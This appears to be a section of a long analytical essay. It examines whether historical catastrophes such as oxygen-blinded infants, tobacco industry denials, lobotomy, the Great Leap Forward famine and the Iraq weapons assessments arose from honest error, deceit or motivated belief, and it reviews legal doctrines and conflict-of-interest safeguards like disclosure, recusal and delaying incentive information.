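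One test is whether disinterested people with the same information made the same mistake. If most of them did, an interest isn't needed to explain it, although it may still have contributed. Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, found that shares recommended by analysts at a company's own underwriter did worse than those recommended by unaffiliated brokers. This suggests that the underwriters' analysts made errors that others avoided, but doesn't show whether they were biased, lying or drawn to companies they already admired. Disinterested people seldom have exactly the same information, and after any disaster investigators can find somebody who predicted it. Investigators should therefore choose the comparison group by what its members knew and stood to gain, before checking who turned out to be right.

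## Were historical catastrophes caused by error, deceit or motivated belief?

Most of the tests for a single case require private papers, which usually become public only after an inquiry, a lawsuit or the opening of an archive. Five catastrophes left enough records to try these tests. The blinding of premature babies by oxygen comes close to honest error, and the tobacco companies' denials come close to deceit. Historians still argue about lobotomy, the Great Leap Forward in China and the assessments of Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion.

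### Oxygen for premature babies

In the 1940s hospitals began to use incubators that could keep a premature baby in a high concentration of oxygen for weeks. More babies survived. According to *Retinopathy of Prematurity*, a history of the resulting eye disease, doctors thought oxygen was good for everyone and had no reliable way to monitor how much a baby got. They used concentrations above 70% and sometimes close to 85%, compared with 21% in ordinary air. *NeOProM*, the plan for a later analysis of oxygen trials, reports that the disease had blinded about 10,000 infants by 1954.

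Doctors and incubator makers had some stake in the reputation of oxygen treatment, but doctors had no obvious incentive to give a baby 70% oxygen when 40% would have been enough.

The evidence was also confusing. *Oxygen saturation targets in neonatal care* says the disease first appeared in print in 1942 and that doctors thought the membrane behind the eye was an abnormal growth of fetal tissue. *Translational Research in Retinopathy of Prematurity* lists three theories from the 1950s, in which the cause was a lack of oxygen, too much oxygen, or the shock of its withdrawal. One researcher reported that the disease appeared after babies left high oxygen and became less active when they returned to it. A conscientious doctor who read that might well have given more oxygen.

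Randomised trials between 1954 and 1956 established that giving premature babies high levels of oxygen could blind them. *Oxygen diffusion kinetics, buffering capacity and phenotype* describes one of them, the National Cooperative Study, which assigned babies under 1,500 grams to either more than 50% oxygen for 28 days or a reduced amount. Reducing the oxygen halved the rate of blinding disease, and about the same share of babies died in each group (22% and 21%).

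Doctors then restricted premature babies to less than 40% oxygen, which was also a disaster. Over the next 20 years, more than 150,000 premature babies died because their lungs could not supply enough oxygen. A later estimate was that 16 babies died for each one whose sight was saved. The National Cooperative Study had enrolled only babies who had survived their first 48 hours, so it could not have detected earlier deaths.

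The overcorrection is good evidence that the original mistake was honest. If doctors had believed in oxygen because it suited them, we would expect them to have resisted the trial results, but they restricted oxygen more than the results justified. Some doctors may have been exceptions, since anyone who had given oxygen to hundreds of babies had a strong reason not to believe that it had blinded some of them. But the profession as a whole changed its practice quickly, so that reason can't have had much influence.

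### The tobacco companies' denials

In 1953 the presidents of five American cigarette companies met to discuss their response to public worry about smoking. In January 1954 the companies published a full-page newspaper advertisement saying nobody had proved that smoking caused lung cancer. They held to this "open question" position for more than forty years and plainly gained from it. In 2014 the US Surgeon General attributed more than 20 million premature deaths since 1964 to smoking, though many of those who died would have smoked whatever the companies said.

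The US government sued tobacco companies in 1999, and after a nine-month trial Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had conducted a scheme to defraud smokers. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of her decision in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009). The Supreme Court declined in June 2010 to hear further appeals, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*.

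The date of a company's statement matters, as the date did for Clifford's shipowner. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, accepted that scientists had not reached a consensus before 1964, though she found that the companies privately recognised the growing evidence. An executive who called the question open in 1955 was misleading people about what his own company thought, but many scientists would have agreed with what he said. Reynolds was still calling the link "an open controversy" 28 years after its own scientists had called the presence of carcinogens in cigarettes well established.

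The companies' private record is very different from their public one. William Farone, a scientist at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified that he never met a colleague there who denied that smoking caused disease. When he raised the evidence with executives, they discussed how the company should respond and did not dispute the science. The public relations head of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, warned its president that their basic position was open to the charge of "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes". The companies knew that smokers of low-tar cigarettes inhaled more deeply to get the same nicotine, and for a time they understood this better than government scientists did. They still advertised those brands to people worried about their health. Kessler found that they had suppressed research and documents.

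The companies' best reply concerned the intent of individuals. Altria Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010) asked the Supreme Court whether a corporation can intend fraud if there is no evidence that any particular person in it did. R.J. Reynolds (2010) argued that nobody had even alleged that an individual said something he believed to be false. The appeals court had also doubted that a company can have a "collective intent" that none of its officers has, but it pointed to direct evidence about individuals in some instances. In 1971 the president of Philip Morris denied on television that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their babies, although his head of research had told him otherwise two years earlier.

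The judges inferred from most executives' rank that they knew what their own research departments had found, and thought it absurd that people so senior would not. They added that these executives were at the very least reckless about the truth. A few could still have been motivated believers who read every memo and found reasons to doubt it, like Kunda's coffee drinkers, though Farone's account suggests there weren't many. The court did not need to distinguish such people from liars, because recklessness was enough for liability.

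Second-hand smoke is a less clear case. The tobacco companies feared that their own studies would give unfavourable results, so they set up a seemingly independent research centre to coordinate and fund the work. That looks like wilful ignorance, but the court also found that the companies became aware of the risk and misled the public about it.

### Walter Freeman and lobotomy

A lobotomy cuts connections between the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced the operation in the mid-1930s as a treatment for mental illness, and in 1936 the neurologist Walter Freeman and the neurosurgeon James Watts brought it to the United States. Freeman promoted it vigorously and, by most estimates, took part in around 3,500 operations. In England and Wales, more than 10,000 patients had the operation between 1942 and 1954, according to *Family influence and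 psychiatric care*. Some patients died. *Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network* reports that many survivors lost initiative, stopped caring about things, behaved without restraint or could no longer plan.

Freeman gained fame from lobotomy, and Moniz won a Nobel Prize for it in 1949. Asylums also benefited, because they were badly overcrowded and patients quieted by the operation could sometimes go home.

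The early evidence for psychosurgery was poor. Moniz reported that 14 of his first 20 patients improved, but he had no comparison group and judged the results himself. *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery* notes that in 1937 he called the operation "always safe" without reporting any adverse events. *A historical overview on the rise and downfall of psychosurgery* (Porfyri and Tarantili, 2025) describes the first American patient, Alice Hammatt, who had depression. Her operation counted as a success even though six days later she was agitated and disoriented and had trouble with language.

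Counting that as a success looks like motivated reasoning, but doctors with much less at stake than Freeman made similar judgments. In England and Wales they reported that more than 40% of patients recovered or greatly improved. Doctors had almost nothing else to offer people with severe mental illness, and medical ethics at the time allowed them to accept serious side effects on a patient's behalf. The historian Jack Pressman argued in *Last Resort* (1998) that lobotomy was a reasonable treatment by the standards of its day. On this view, Freeman was wrong in the same way as most of his profession, and his ambition does little to explain why.

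Pressman's argument is convincing for the ordinary hospital psychiatrist of the 1940s but less so for Freeman's later career. Freeman and Watts at first advised keeping lobotomy for severe cases that nothing else had helped. *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* describes how Freeman, emboldened by early success, took up a quicker method in which he pushed an instrument resembling an ice pick through the eye socket. Watts had seen the same patients and built much of his reputation on lobotomy, yet he objected to the new method, and the partnership broke down. Freeman went on operating until 1967, thirteen years after the first effective antipsychotic drug reached American hospitals.

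Freeman was very probably sincere. He spent years travelling to find former patients and see how they were, which he would hardly have done if he knew he had harmed them. Motivated belief is therefore the best description of him in his later career, but it is uncertain. A stubborn man with no interest in fame might have done the same things after seeing a few striking recoveries. To tell these two explanations apart, someone would need to show from Freeman's case notes that he questioned his failures harder than his successes.

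### Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, which moved peasants into large communes and tens of millions of farm workers into industry. Harvests fell, but officials reported enormous increases and the state took grain on the strength of the reports. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, give estimates of between 16 and 30 million deaths in the famine that followed. Nobody at the top or the bottom of the government gained from the deaths, but many people gained from the belief that the harvest was good. What they actually believed seems to have depended on their rank:

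| Rank | What suggests their state of mind | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| Village and county officials | Could see the fields; some intercepted letters about starvation | Deceit, mostly out of fear |
| Provincial leaders | Quietly sold grain back to starving villages while reporting high yields | Deceit |
| Mao and the central government | Exported grain and reduced planting | Motivated belief about the harvest, wilful ignorance about the famine |

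The local reports were lies. In June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare, and by September officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes per hectare for rice, dozens of times what a good modern field produces. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures overstated their 1958 output, by from 13% in Jilin to 308% in Shandong. The director of the national statistics bureau advised his provincial counterparts to report whatever pleased their leaders and to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them later.

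Fear explains much of the false reporting of harvests during China's Great Leap Forward. In 1957 and 1958 the Communist Party branded nearly half a million people as "rightists", many of them government employees. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) compared about 1,400 counties and found that where the purge had more victims, officials later exaggerated harvests more and took more grain, and more people died. Harsher officials might have caused both the purges and the deaths, so the paper also compared counties that the Party captured slightly earlier or later in the civil war. Those captured later had more purge victims, for reasons unconnected with the harvest, and they also had higher death rates. An official who lies to stay out of a labour camp is deceiving people for his own benefit, but the term "self-interest" seems to understate the coercion.

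Ambition may well have mattered, but the evidence for it is weaker. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) reported that provinces took about 3% more grain if their leaders were alternate members of the Party's Central Committee, who could still hope for full membership. The American Political Science Review, which published the article, has since warned that errors may make the article's core findings unreliable.

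Fan and colleagues compared what the provinces and Beijing knew about the famine by looking at what each did with grain. Beijing decided how much grain left each province. Provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry villages, and Beijing mostly did not see those figures. By 1959 at the latest, provincial officials were selling more grain back to villages where the famine was worse. Beijing did not start taking less grain from the worst-hit provinces until 1961, after more than 14 million people had died. The provinces evidently knew about the famine, but Beijing behaved as if it did not.

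A government that knew and didn't care would also have gone on taking the grain. Some historians think Mao's government knew and didn't care, and cite his remark at a March 1959 meeting that it was "better to let half the people die" so that the other half could eat their fill. Bernstein (2013), in *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, reads the remark as hyperbole, because Mao had shown real concern a few months earlier over 40,000 deaths in Yunnan. Bernstein adds that subordinates may have taken it literally.

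The best evidence that Mao believed the harvest was large is that he and his colleagues worried about having too much grain, and the area sown with it fell by about 10% in 1959. Even a callous leader has no reason to plant less when he knows that grain is short, since he needs it for the cities and for export. The leaders also knew that local officials were inflating their figures, but they didn't correct for it nearly enough. In November 1958 the vice-premier for agriculture allowed for exaggeration and still estimated the harvest at 425 million tons, with 375 million as the worst case. The actual harvest was about 200 million tons.

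Bernstein rejects the idea that Mao was simply misled. In an earlier article, *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), he points out that in late 1958 Mao condemned the overwork and hunger the Leap was causing and recognised that political pressure on officials was a major cause. After the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap in July 1959, Mao purged him, began a new campaign against "rightists" and revived the policies he had condemned. Bernstein concludes that Mao "wilfully ignored" what he had learned. When Mao finally wanted the truth, in late 1960, he sent his own bodyguards to their home villages to find it, which he could have done a year earlier.

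Both accounts can be right, because they concern different beliefs. Mao probably did think there was plenty of grain, but he thought so partly because he had punished the people who would have told him otherwise. By then, he also had good reason to expect that his campaign would starve people.

*Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962* (Bramall, 2011) argues against placing responsibility squarely on Mao and the leadership, though it accepts that their zeal contributed significantly to the deaths. Provincial death rates give this argument some support. In 1960 the rate was 68.6 per 1,000 in Anhui and only 12.3 in Shaanxi, although Mao led both, so his state of mind can't explain the whole famine.

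### The assessments of Iraqi weapons

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, arguing that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones, but no stockpiles existed. By the time British combat forces left in 2009, the war had killed 179 British troops, almost 4,500 Americans and more than 100,000 Iraqis, according to MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016). Belief in the weapons supported a policy that President George W. Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, already favoured. Intelligence analysts had a different interest, because they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and did not want to do so again.

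Three official inquiries reached different conclusions about political pressure, partly because they asked different questions. The American inquiry, the WMD Commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, interviewed hundreds of experts. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called the agencies' information "dead wrong" and cleared the administration of distorting it, according to The Washington Times (2005). The commission found no analyst who had changed a judgment under political pressure, but accepted that the atmosphere had not encouraged scepticism.

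Critics thought this let the White House off too easily. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the commission's mandate covered only the agencies' performance, which left open whether too much White House pressure had caused the failure. Slate's *No Politics, Please—We're Spies* praised the commission's account of incompetence in the agencies but called its conclusion about politics laughable. Asking analysts about pressure is also a weak test, because an analyst who knew which answer his superiors wanted might sincerely underestimate how much that knowledge affected him, like the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments.

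In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported in July 2004 that it had found no deliberate distortion. But it thought the government's published dossier on Iraqi weapons had made claims as strong as the intelligence allowed and left out important warnings about how limited that intelligence was. It also thought that writing a document to support a policy had made it harder for the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, to stay neutral.

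Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in 2016, was harsher about how Blair had used the intelligence. It concluded that his government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war* explains that Blair's foreword to the dossier called Iraq a current and serious threat to British interests. Blair believed this, but the Joint Intelligence Committee had not said it. Chilcot did not accuse him of lying and, as The Independent reported, expressly declined to question his belief.

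There is a strong case that the belief that Iraq had some weapons of mass destruction was an honest error. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and hidden weapons programmes from inspectors in the 1990s. Officials in countries that opposed the war also suspected it of having such weapons, so a wish for war isn't needed to explain the belief. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure for the CIA, argued that the analysts' conclusion was the most plausible one available and that their mistake was to be so sure of it.

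British officials' confidence that Iraq had weapons is harder to excuse after UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles. Chilcot described an ingrained belief among officials that Iraq both had weapons and could hide them from inspectors. Anyone who believes this will learn little from an inspection that finds nothing. An official who is 90% sure that the weapons exist, and thinks inspectors would miss them 80% of the time, should still be 88% sure after a search finds nothing. If he thought inspectors would miss them only 30% of the time, he should drop to 73%. So an honest official could have stayed confident if he had good grounds for doubting that inspectors would find the weapons. But Chilcot also found that neither the intelligence committee nor the policymakers ever examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons. Nobody in government had much reason to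 want that possibility examined, although experiments in which people are told to consider the opposite suggest that this was the step most likely to help.

Blair claimed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and the inquiries give good grounds for thinking he believed it. He also claimed that the intelligence had established beyond doubt that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Chilcot found that the intelligence had not established this. Blair had read the reports, but the inquiries give much weaker grounds for deciding whether he believed this second claim. Perhaps his conviction about the weapons made the reports look stronger to him than they were, which would be motivated belief, or perhaps he knew he was exaggerating. Some mortgage bankers were in a similar position, because they believed what they said about house prices but not what they said about the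 loans.

### How common is the middle category?

These five cases can't show how often catastrophes come from motivated belief. Even if the three disputed cases all belonged wholly in that category and the five were a random sample of catastrophes, the 95% confidence interval for the share caused by motivated belief would run from about 15% to 95%.

The five cases are also far from a random sample. Oxygen and tobacco were chosen because they are unusually clear, and the other three because people argue about them. All five were famous disasters, and a motivated belief that happened to turn out well would not have led to an inquiry. The surviving evidence is uneven too, because lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to hand over their files, while a company that was never sued may have kept equally bad secrets and now look merely mistaken.

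It isn't obvious whether to count events, people or deaths, and each would give a different answer. The Great Leap Forward was one famine, but it involved county officials who lied out of fear and a leader who probably believed in the harvest they reported. A large comparison within one catastrophe, such as He and Wu's study of Chinese counties, can measure how much fear changed what officials did, but not how many of them believed their own figures.

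The cases give some support to a more modest claim. Sincere people in power, with much to gain from a belief, have held on to it despite evidence that persuaded others, as Freeman did when Watts would not follow him. To learn how common this is, researchers would have to choose decisions to study without regard to how they turned out. For example, they might take every new surgical procedure that hospitals adopted in a given decade and have people who don't know the outcomes judge how each procedure's promoters handled the early evidence.

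## What can blame, law and conflict-of-interest rules do about sincere bias?

People can agree that Walter Freeman sincerely believed in lobotomy and still disagree about how much to blame him. On one view, his sincerity excuses him, because people usually blame others for ill will or for knowingly putting someone at risk, and a doctor who is sure he is helping is guilty of neither. The philosopher Gideon Rosen defended a strict version of this view in 2004. He argued that someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if he is to blame for the ignorance, which requires that he earlier did something he knew was wrong. Outsiders can rarely identify such an act, so Rosen concluded that they can rarely be confident in blaming anyone.

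Clifford's shipowner might be guilty even by this standard, if he knew when he first pushed his doubts away that he ought to order a survey. A junior banker who picked up her colleagues' optimism about house prices may never have pushed away a doubt that she knew she ought to check.

Clifford held that people are responsible for how they form their beliefs. Aristotle made a similar point in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, noting that lawmakers punish people for ignorance they brought on themselves, and double the penalty for drunken offenders because they could have stayed sober. But people don't decide to be biased the way they decide to drink. If they search their memories selectively without noticing, blaming them for it seems a little like blaming them for poor eyesight.

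William FitzPatrick took a middle view in his 2008 reply to Rosen, arguing that ignorance is culpable when someone could reasonably have been expected to avoid it and failed to because of vices such as laziness, arrogance or dogmatism. This seems the most defensible of these views, but applying it requires deciding what the person should have noticed. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments couldn't see most of their own bias, but people can usually see their own interests. The shipowner knew what an overhaul would cost him, and he could have asked himself whether he would order a survey if his own children were sailing. It seems fairer to blame him for ignoring an obvious interest and skipping the ordinary precautions against it than for failing to detect his bias.

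### Good faith and wilful blindness

In criminal law, sincerity can be a complete defence. John Cheek, an American airline pilot, stopped filing tax returns in the early 1980s after a group of tax protesters persuaded him that wages were not income. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that if he honestly believed the law did not require him to pay, he had not wilfully broken it, even if his belief was unreasonable. The belief had saved him a lot of money, but a jury could treat that only as a reason to doubt that he really held it. At his retrial, a jury convicted him.

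Company law is stricter about personal interests. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith, and honestly believed they were serving the company. If the directors stood to gain personally, the courts drop the presumption and usually require them to show that the deal was fair. Directors can also lose the protection if they were grossly careless in informing themselves, as in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), where a board had approved the sale of its company after a two-hour meeting. Neither rule requires proof that a director was dishonest.

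*Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) is the leading American case on people who avoid learning the truth. SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its appearance. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. He did not find SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the product.

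The Supreme Court held that Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that the sales it encouraged would infringe a patent, but that wilful blindness counts as knowledge. Under the majority opinion, as published by FindLaw, a defendant is wilfully blind if it subjectively believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk", which the majority thought too loose. Pentalpha still lost, mainly because it had withheld information from its own lawyer.

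The majority also distinguished wilful blindness from two less serious states of mind. Applied to Clifford's story, the distinctions look like this:

| State of mind | What it requires | A shipowner who fits |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowing the fact | Has read a survey showing that the ship is rotten |
| Wilful blindness | Thinking the fact highly probable and acting to avoid confirming it | Thinks the ship is probably rotten and sends the surveyor away |
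| Recklessness | Knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk | Knows there is a fair chance that the ship is rotten and sends her out |
| Negligence | Not knowing of such a risk, when one should have | Has persuaded himself that the ship is sound |

A motivated believer normally belongs in the bottom row, because he no longer thinks the unwelcome fact is probable. Awkwardly, this means that the more thoroughly someone deceives himself, the less serious his offence. Dates can help a prosecutor, because if the owner sent the surveyor away in March, while he still thought the ship was probably rotten, his peace of mind in April does not undo that. But the test is much easier to apply to outward acts, such as withholding facts from a lawyer, than to an owner who stops thinking about his doubts.

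The majority gave two reasons for treating wilful blindness as knowledge. The traditional one is that people who shield themselves from the truth are just as culpable as people who know it. The other is that anyone who knows enough to avoid the proof in effect knows the fact. The second reason is plausible for Pentalpha but not for someone who has come to believe the opposite. Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not stretch a statute by analogy. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* says the decision could apply beyond patents, to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

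Legislators could punish motivated belief as severely as deceit, but people can nearly always find a motive for someone's belief, especially jurors who already know how the decision turned out. Most efforts to deal with sincere bias therefore apply before the decision is made, through conflict-of-interest rules.

### Safeguards that assume bias is a choice

Dana points out that many of these rules may rest on the idea that people give in to a conflict of interest deliberately. The common safeguards differ a good deal in how far they depend on that idea:

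| Safeguard | Intended effect | Does it rely on people choosing or noticing their bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Bias costs more than it earns | Yes, they must know when they are giving in to it |
| Education | People catch and correct their own bias | Yes, they must be able to see it |
| Disclosure | The audience discounts the advice | Partly; the audience must know how much to discount |
| Recusal | Someone without the interest decides | No, unless people judge for themselves when to step aside |
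| Removing the interest | The person has nothing to gain | No |
| Delaying information about the incentive | The person forms a view before having a reason to slant it | No, unless it is voluntary |

Penalties can deter bribery and make people comply with other rules, such as a duty to disclose. Sincere bias is hard to prove as well as hard to deter. Dana explains that researchers detect bias by comparing groups, such as doctors who attended a drug company's event and doctors who didn't. But a disciplinary panel has to judge a single doctor, who may have preferred the drug on its merits.

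The timing of a penalty probably matters too. Like a large stake in Bénabou and Tirole's model, a penalty discourages denial while a person can still stop, but may encourage it once he has committed himself. A penalty for skipping a required step, such as a survey, avoids most of these difficulties, because an owner knows whether he ordered a survey and an inspector can check.

Education works badly for a different reason: many doctors don't think they are influenced themselves. In a survey of medical residents that Dana cites, 61% said that drug promotions did not influence their own practice, but only 16% said this of other doctors. In another study, drug companies paid for 20 doctors at one institution to attend seminars about two drugs. All but one had said beforehand that the seminars would not affect them, but the institution's use of both drugs rose afterwards. Teaching doctors the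 rules on gifts helps them identify which gifts are acceptable, at least on a questionnaire. But medical students who felt better educated about the drug industry were also less sceptical of it, although the survey can't show whether the teaching was the cause.

Limited evidence suggests that people see their own bias as closer to other people's if they learn specifically that bias is unconscious. That might make doctors more willing to accept rules, even if it leaves them as biased as before. Dana suggests teaching doctors to recognise which relationships cause bias so that they can avoid those relationships, which seems more realistic than telling them to stay objective after accepting a gift.

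Some interventions get people to look at different evidence without asking them to detect their own bias. Babcock and colleagues' litigants became much less biased when they had to list the weaknesses in their own case. In *Mitigating the Influence of Motivated Reasoning on Auditor Judgment* (2018, revised December 2025), Zhou tried the gentler method of reminding auditors of what they find worthwhile in the work itself. Zhou reasoned that auditors reach convenient conclusions largely because they look at one side of the evidence, and that the reminder might widen their search. Auditors who received it considered more of the evidence against the conclusion their incentives favoured, and the incentives influenced their judgments less.

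This result fits Kunda's account of biased searching well. It contrasts with Spamann's finding that directly reminding law students to be neutral had no detectable effect. But the prompt was given shortly before the task, and an auditor who hears the same prompt before every audit may stop noticing it.

### Disclosure

Disclosure is by far the most popular remedy. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, call it the one constant across conflict-of-interest policies. The argument for it is that people who know an adviser has something to gain can be more skeptical of the advice.

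Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, and Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. The 147 participants were students, who acted as either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more the closer they came to its value. Advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote a suggested value for an estimator. One group of advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, and the other two earned more if the estimator guessed high. In one of those two groups, the estimator also saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion, disclosing how the adviser was paid.

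All the advisers also gave their own best estimate of each jar's value and earned money if it was accurate. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| How the advisers earned money | Average suggestion | Compared with the true average | Compared with the advisers' own estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses, disclosed | $16.48 | −$1.68 | Within $1 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | +$2.00 | +$3.32 |
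| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | +$6.00 | More than +$7 |

Disclosure therefore more than doubled the exaggeration. The estimators discounted the advice, but too little, and Dana reports that disclosure left them significantly worse off. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure. They may be making up for the discount they expect, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

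Even people who know what bias to correct for find it hard to discount advice by the right amount. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population, with a chance of a $100 prize for accuracy. Each question came with a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students also learned that the person suggesting it wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

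The coin experiment is weaker evidence about sincere bias than people sometimes assume. The advisers' private estimates were slightly higher when they gained from high guesses, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the exaggeration came from advisers knowingly writing higher estimates than they believed. The experiment therefore shows that disclosure can make knowingly self-interested advice worse. Advisers may have found it convenient to believe that misleading a warned audience is acceptable, but that would be a bias in their ethical judgment rather than in their estimates of the coins.

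Later experiments disagree about whether disclosure backfires. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, asked whether sanctions, a feature of some real markets, might prevent the harm when combined with disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, accept that some experiments with sanctions, feedback or professional norms have produced better results, but reply that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. When a doctor discloses a consulting fee, it is much less clear to the patient whether the doctor is deliberately misleading them.

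Suppose a treatment has an even chance of being right for a patient. An impartial doctor recommends it 80% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, so her recommendation raises the chance that it is right to 80%. Another doctor, influenced by a fee, also recommends it 80% of the time when it is right, but 50% of the time when it is wrong. His recommendation raises the chance to only 62%. If he discloses the fee, the patient learns that the 20% may have risen, but not by how much. A sincere doctor can't tell the patient, because he doesn't know.

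In the 2011 experiments, Cain and colleagues found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it side by side with unbiased advice. This is an argument for second opinions, and it applies equally whether the first adviser was lying or sincere.

Disclosure might also discourage people from taking on conflicts, but the field evidence on drug companies' payments to doctors, summarised in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, is not very encouraging. A federal law requiring companies to report the payments had little effect on the average payment, but fewer doctors received money and those who did received more. In states that required public posting, payments fell for doctors who had been accepting less than $100 and rose for those accepting more. These studies measured payments, so they don't show whether any doctor's prescribing improved.

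### Taking away the decision or the interest

Recusal means a person with a conflict steps aside and someone else decides. If the rule defines the conflict by the person's situation, nobody has to notice a bias. The Incidental Economist's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* describes Genevieve Pham-Kanter's study of the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new drugs. She examined 15,739 votes by almost 1,400 members between 1997 and 2011. On average, 13% of participants had a financial interest in a company whose product was under review.

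Pham-Kanter found that committee members whose only tie was to the company under review were more likely to vote in its favour, while members with ties to many companies were not. Some of the first group may already have thought well of the company's drugs, but recusal is sensible in either case because it removes a predictable vote. The committee also loses some expertise, and recusal is hardly an option for a head of government, whose job is to make the decision.

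Removing the interest takes away the reason for bias and keeps the expert, but it has to be done thoroughly. Dana cites a review of research suggesting that even small gifts create a feeling of obligation and can change behaviour, and adds that companies would be unlikely to keep paying for pens and notepads that had no effect. Many rules limit only the size of gifts to doctors. This addresses the worry that doctors sell their judgment, which they would not do for a small gift, but it still allows small gifts to influence them. Rules that favour gifts with some benefit to patients can also benefit the doctor personally, because a doctor who receives a $100 anatomical model no longer has to buy one and can spend the $100 on a golf bag.

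Even a complete ban on payments would leave some bias. In Moore and colleagues' study, agents who were paid a flat fee still leaned towards their clients. In Linnainmaa and colleagues' study, Canadian advisers kept buying expensive funds after they had left the industry. Removing an interest probably helps most before a belief has formed, and least when someone has spent a career defending that belief.

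People with conflicts of interest also tend to write the rules about them. Medical professionals with a stake in the matter draft most policies on relations with drug companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Physicians Are Biased* (2012). Zachariah Sharek, Robert Schoen and George Loewenstein asked physicians and financial planners to judge such policies. Both groups were biased against rules that applied to their own profession, though each could see the sense of restricting the other.

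Studying two professions was a good way to address the defence that professionals object to rules because they understand the work. Physicians might see that a rule for doctors wouldn't work in medicine. That could explain one group's answers, and expertise may have influenced both groups. But it would be a coincidence if people who knew a profession from the inside always found that it needed less regulation than outsiders supposed. The researchers recommended involving third parties in writing the rules, which need not exclude the professionals who know how the work is done.

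### Learning the incentive last

The experiments on lawsuits and on investment advice in *Bribing the Self* showed that people are less biased if they examine the evidence before they learn what they stand to gain. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) ran experiments with more than 9,000 participants to measure how many people would choose that order to protect themselves from their own bias.

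Advisers recommended one of two products to a client. Product A paid $2 with a 60% chance. Product B was equally likely to be a good version, which paid $2 with an 80% chance, or a bad one, which paid $2 with a 40% chance. Each adviser saw one random draw from B and could earn a 15-cent commission by recommending a particular product. If the draw paid nothing, B's chance of paying the client fell to 50%, below A's 60%, so an adviser with a commission on B had to choose between the commission and the client's interest.

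When the experimenters set the order and the two interests conflicted, 79% of advisers who learned of the commission first recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62% of those who saw the draw first. Showing both at once worked no better than showing the commission first. Delaying the commission information helped, but most advisers still recommended the product that paid them. Some presumably did so knowingly, out of self-interest, and changing the order does little to prevent that.

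In the main experiment, advisers chose whether to see the draw or their commission first. Among 712 people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law, 55% chose to see the draw first, as did 45% of a general online sample. Such even splits could mean that people didn't care about the order, so in other versions one of the orders cost 5 cents, a third of the commission. In those versions, 30% paid to see the draw first when that order cost money, and 41% paid to see their commission first when that one did.

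About half of the professionals who put off learning their commission, and 41% of the others who did so, said they wanted to limit their bias. One adviser quoted in *Cognitive Flexibility or Moral Commitment?* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, wanted to avoid being "tempted to make a decision out of greed". In a later task, 55% of those who had preferred to see the draw first also chose not to learn their commission until they had given their advice, compared with about 31% of the rest. So a substantial minority of people foresee their own bias well enough to pay a little to prevent it. This is more self-knowledge than research on the bias blind spot would suggest, though it may be easier to foresee a temptation than to recognise its effects afterwards.

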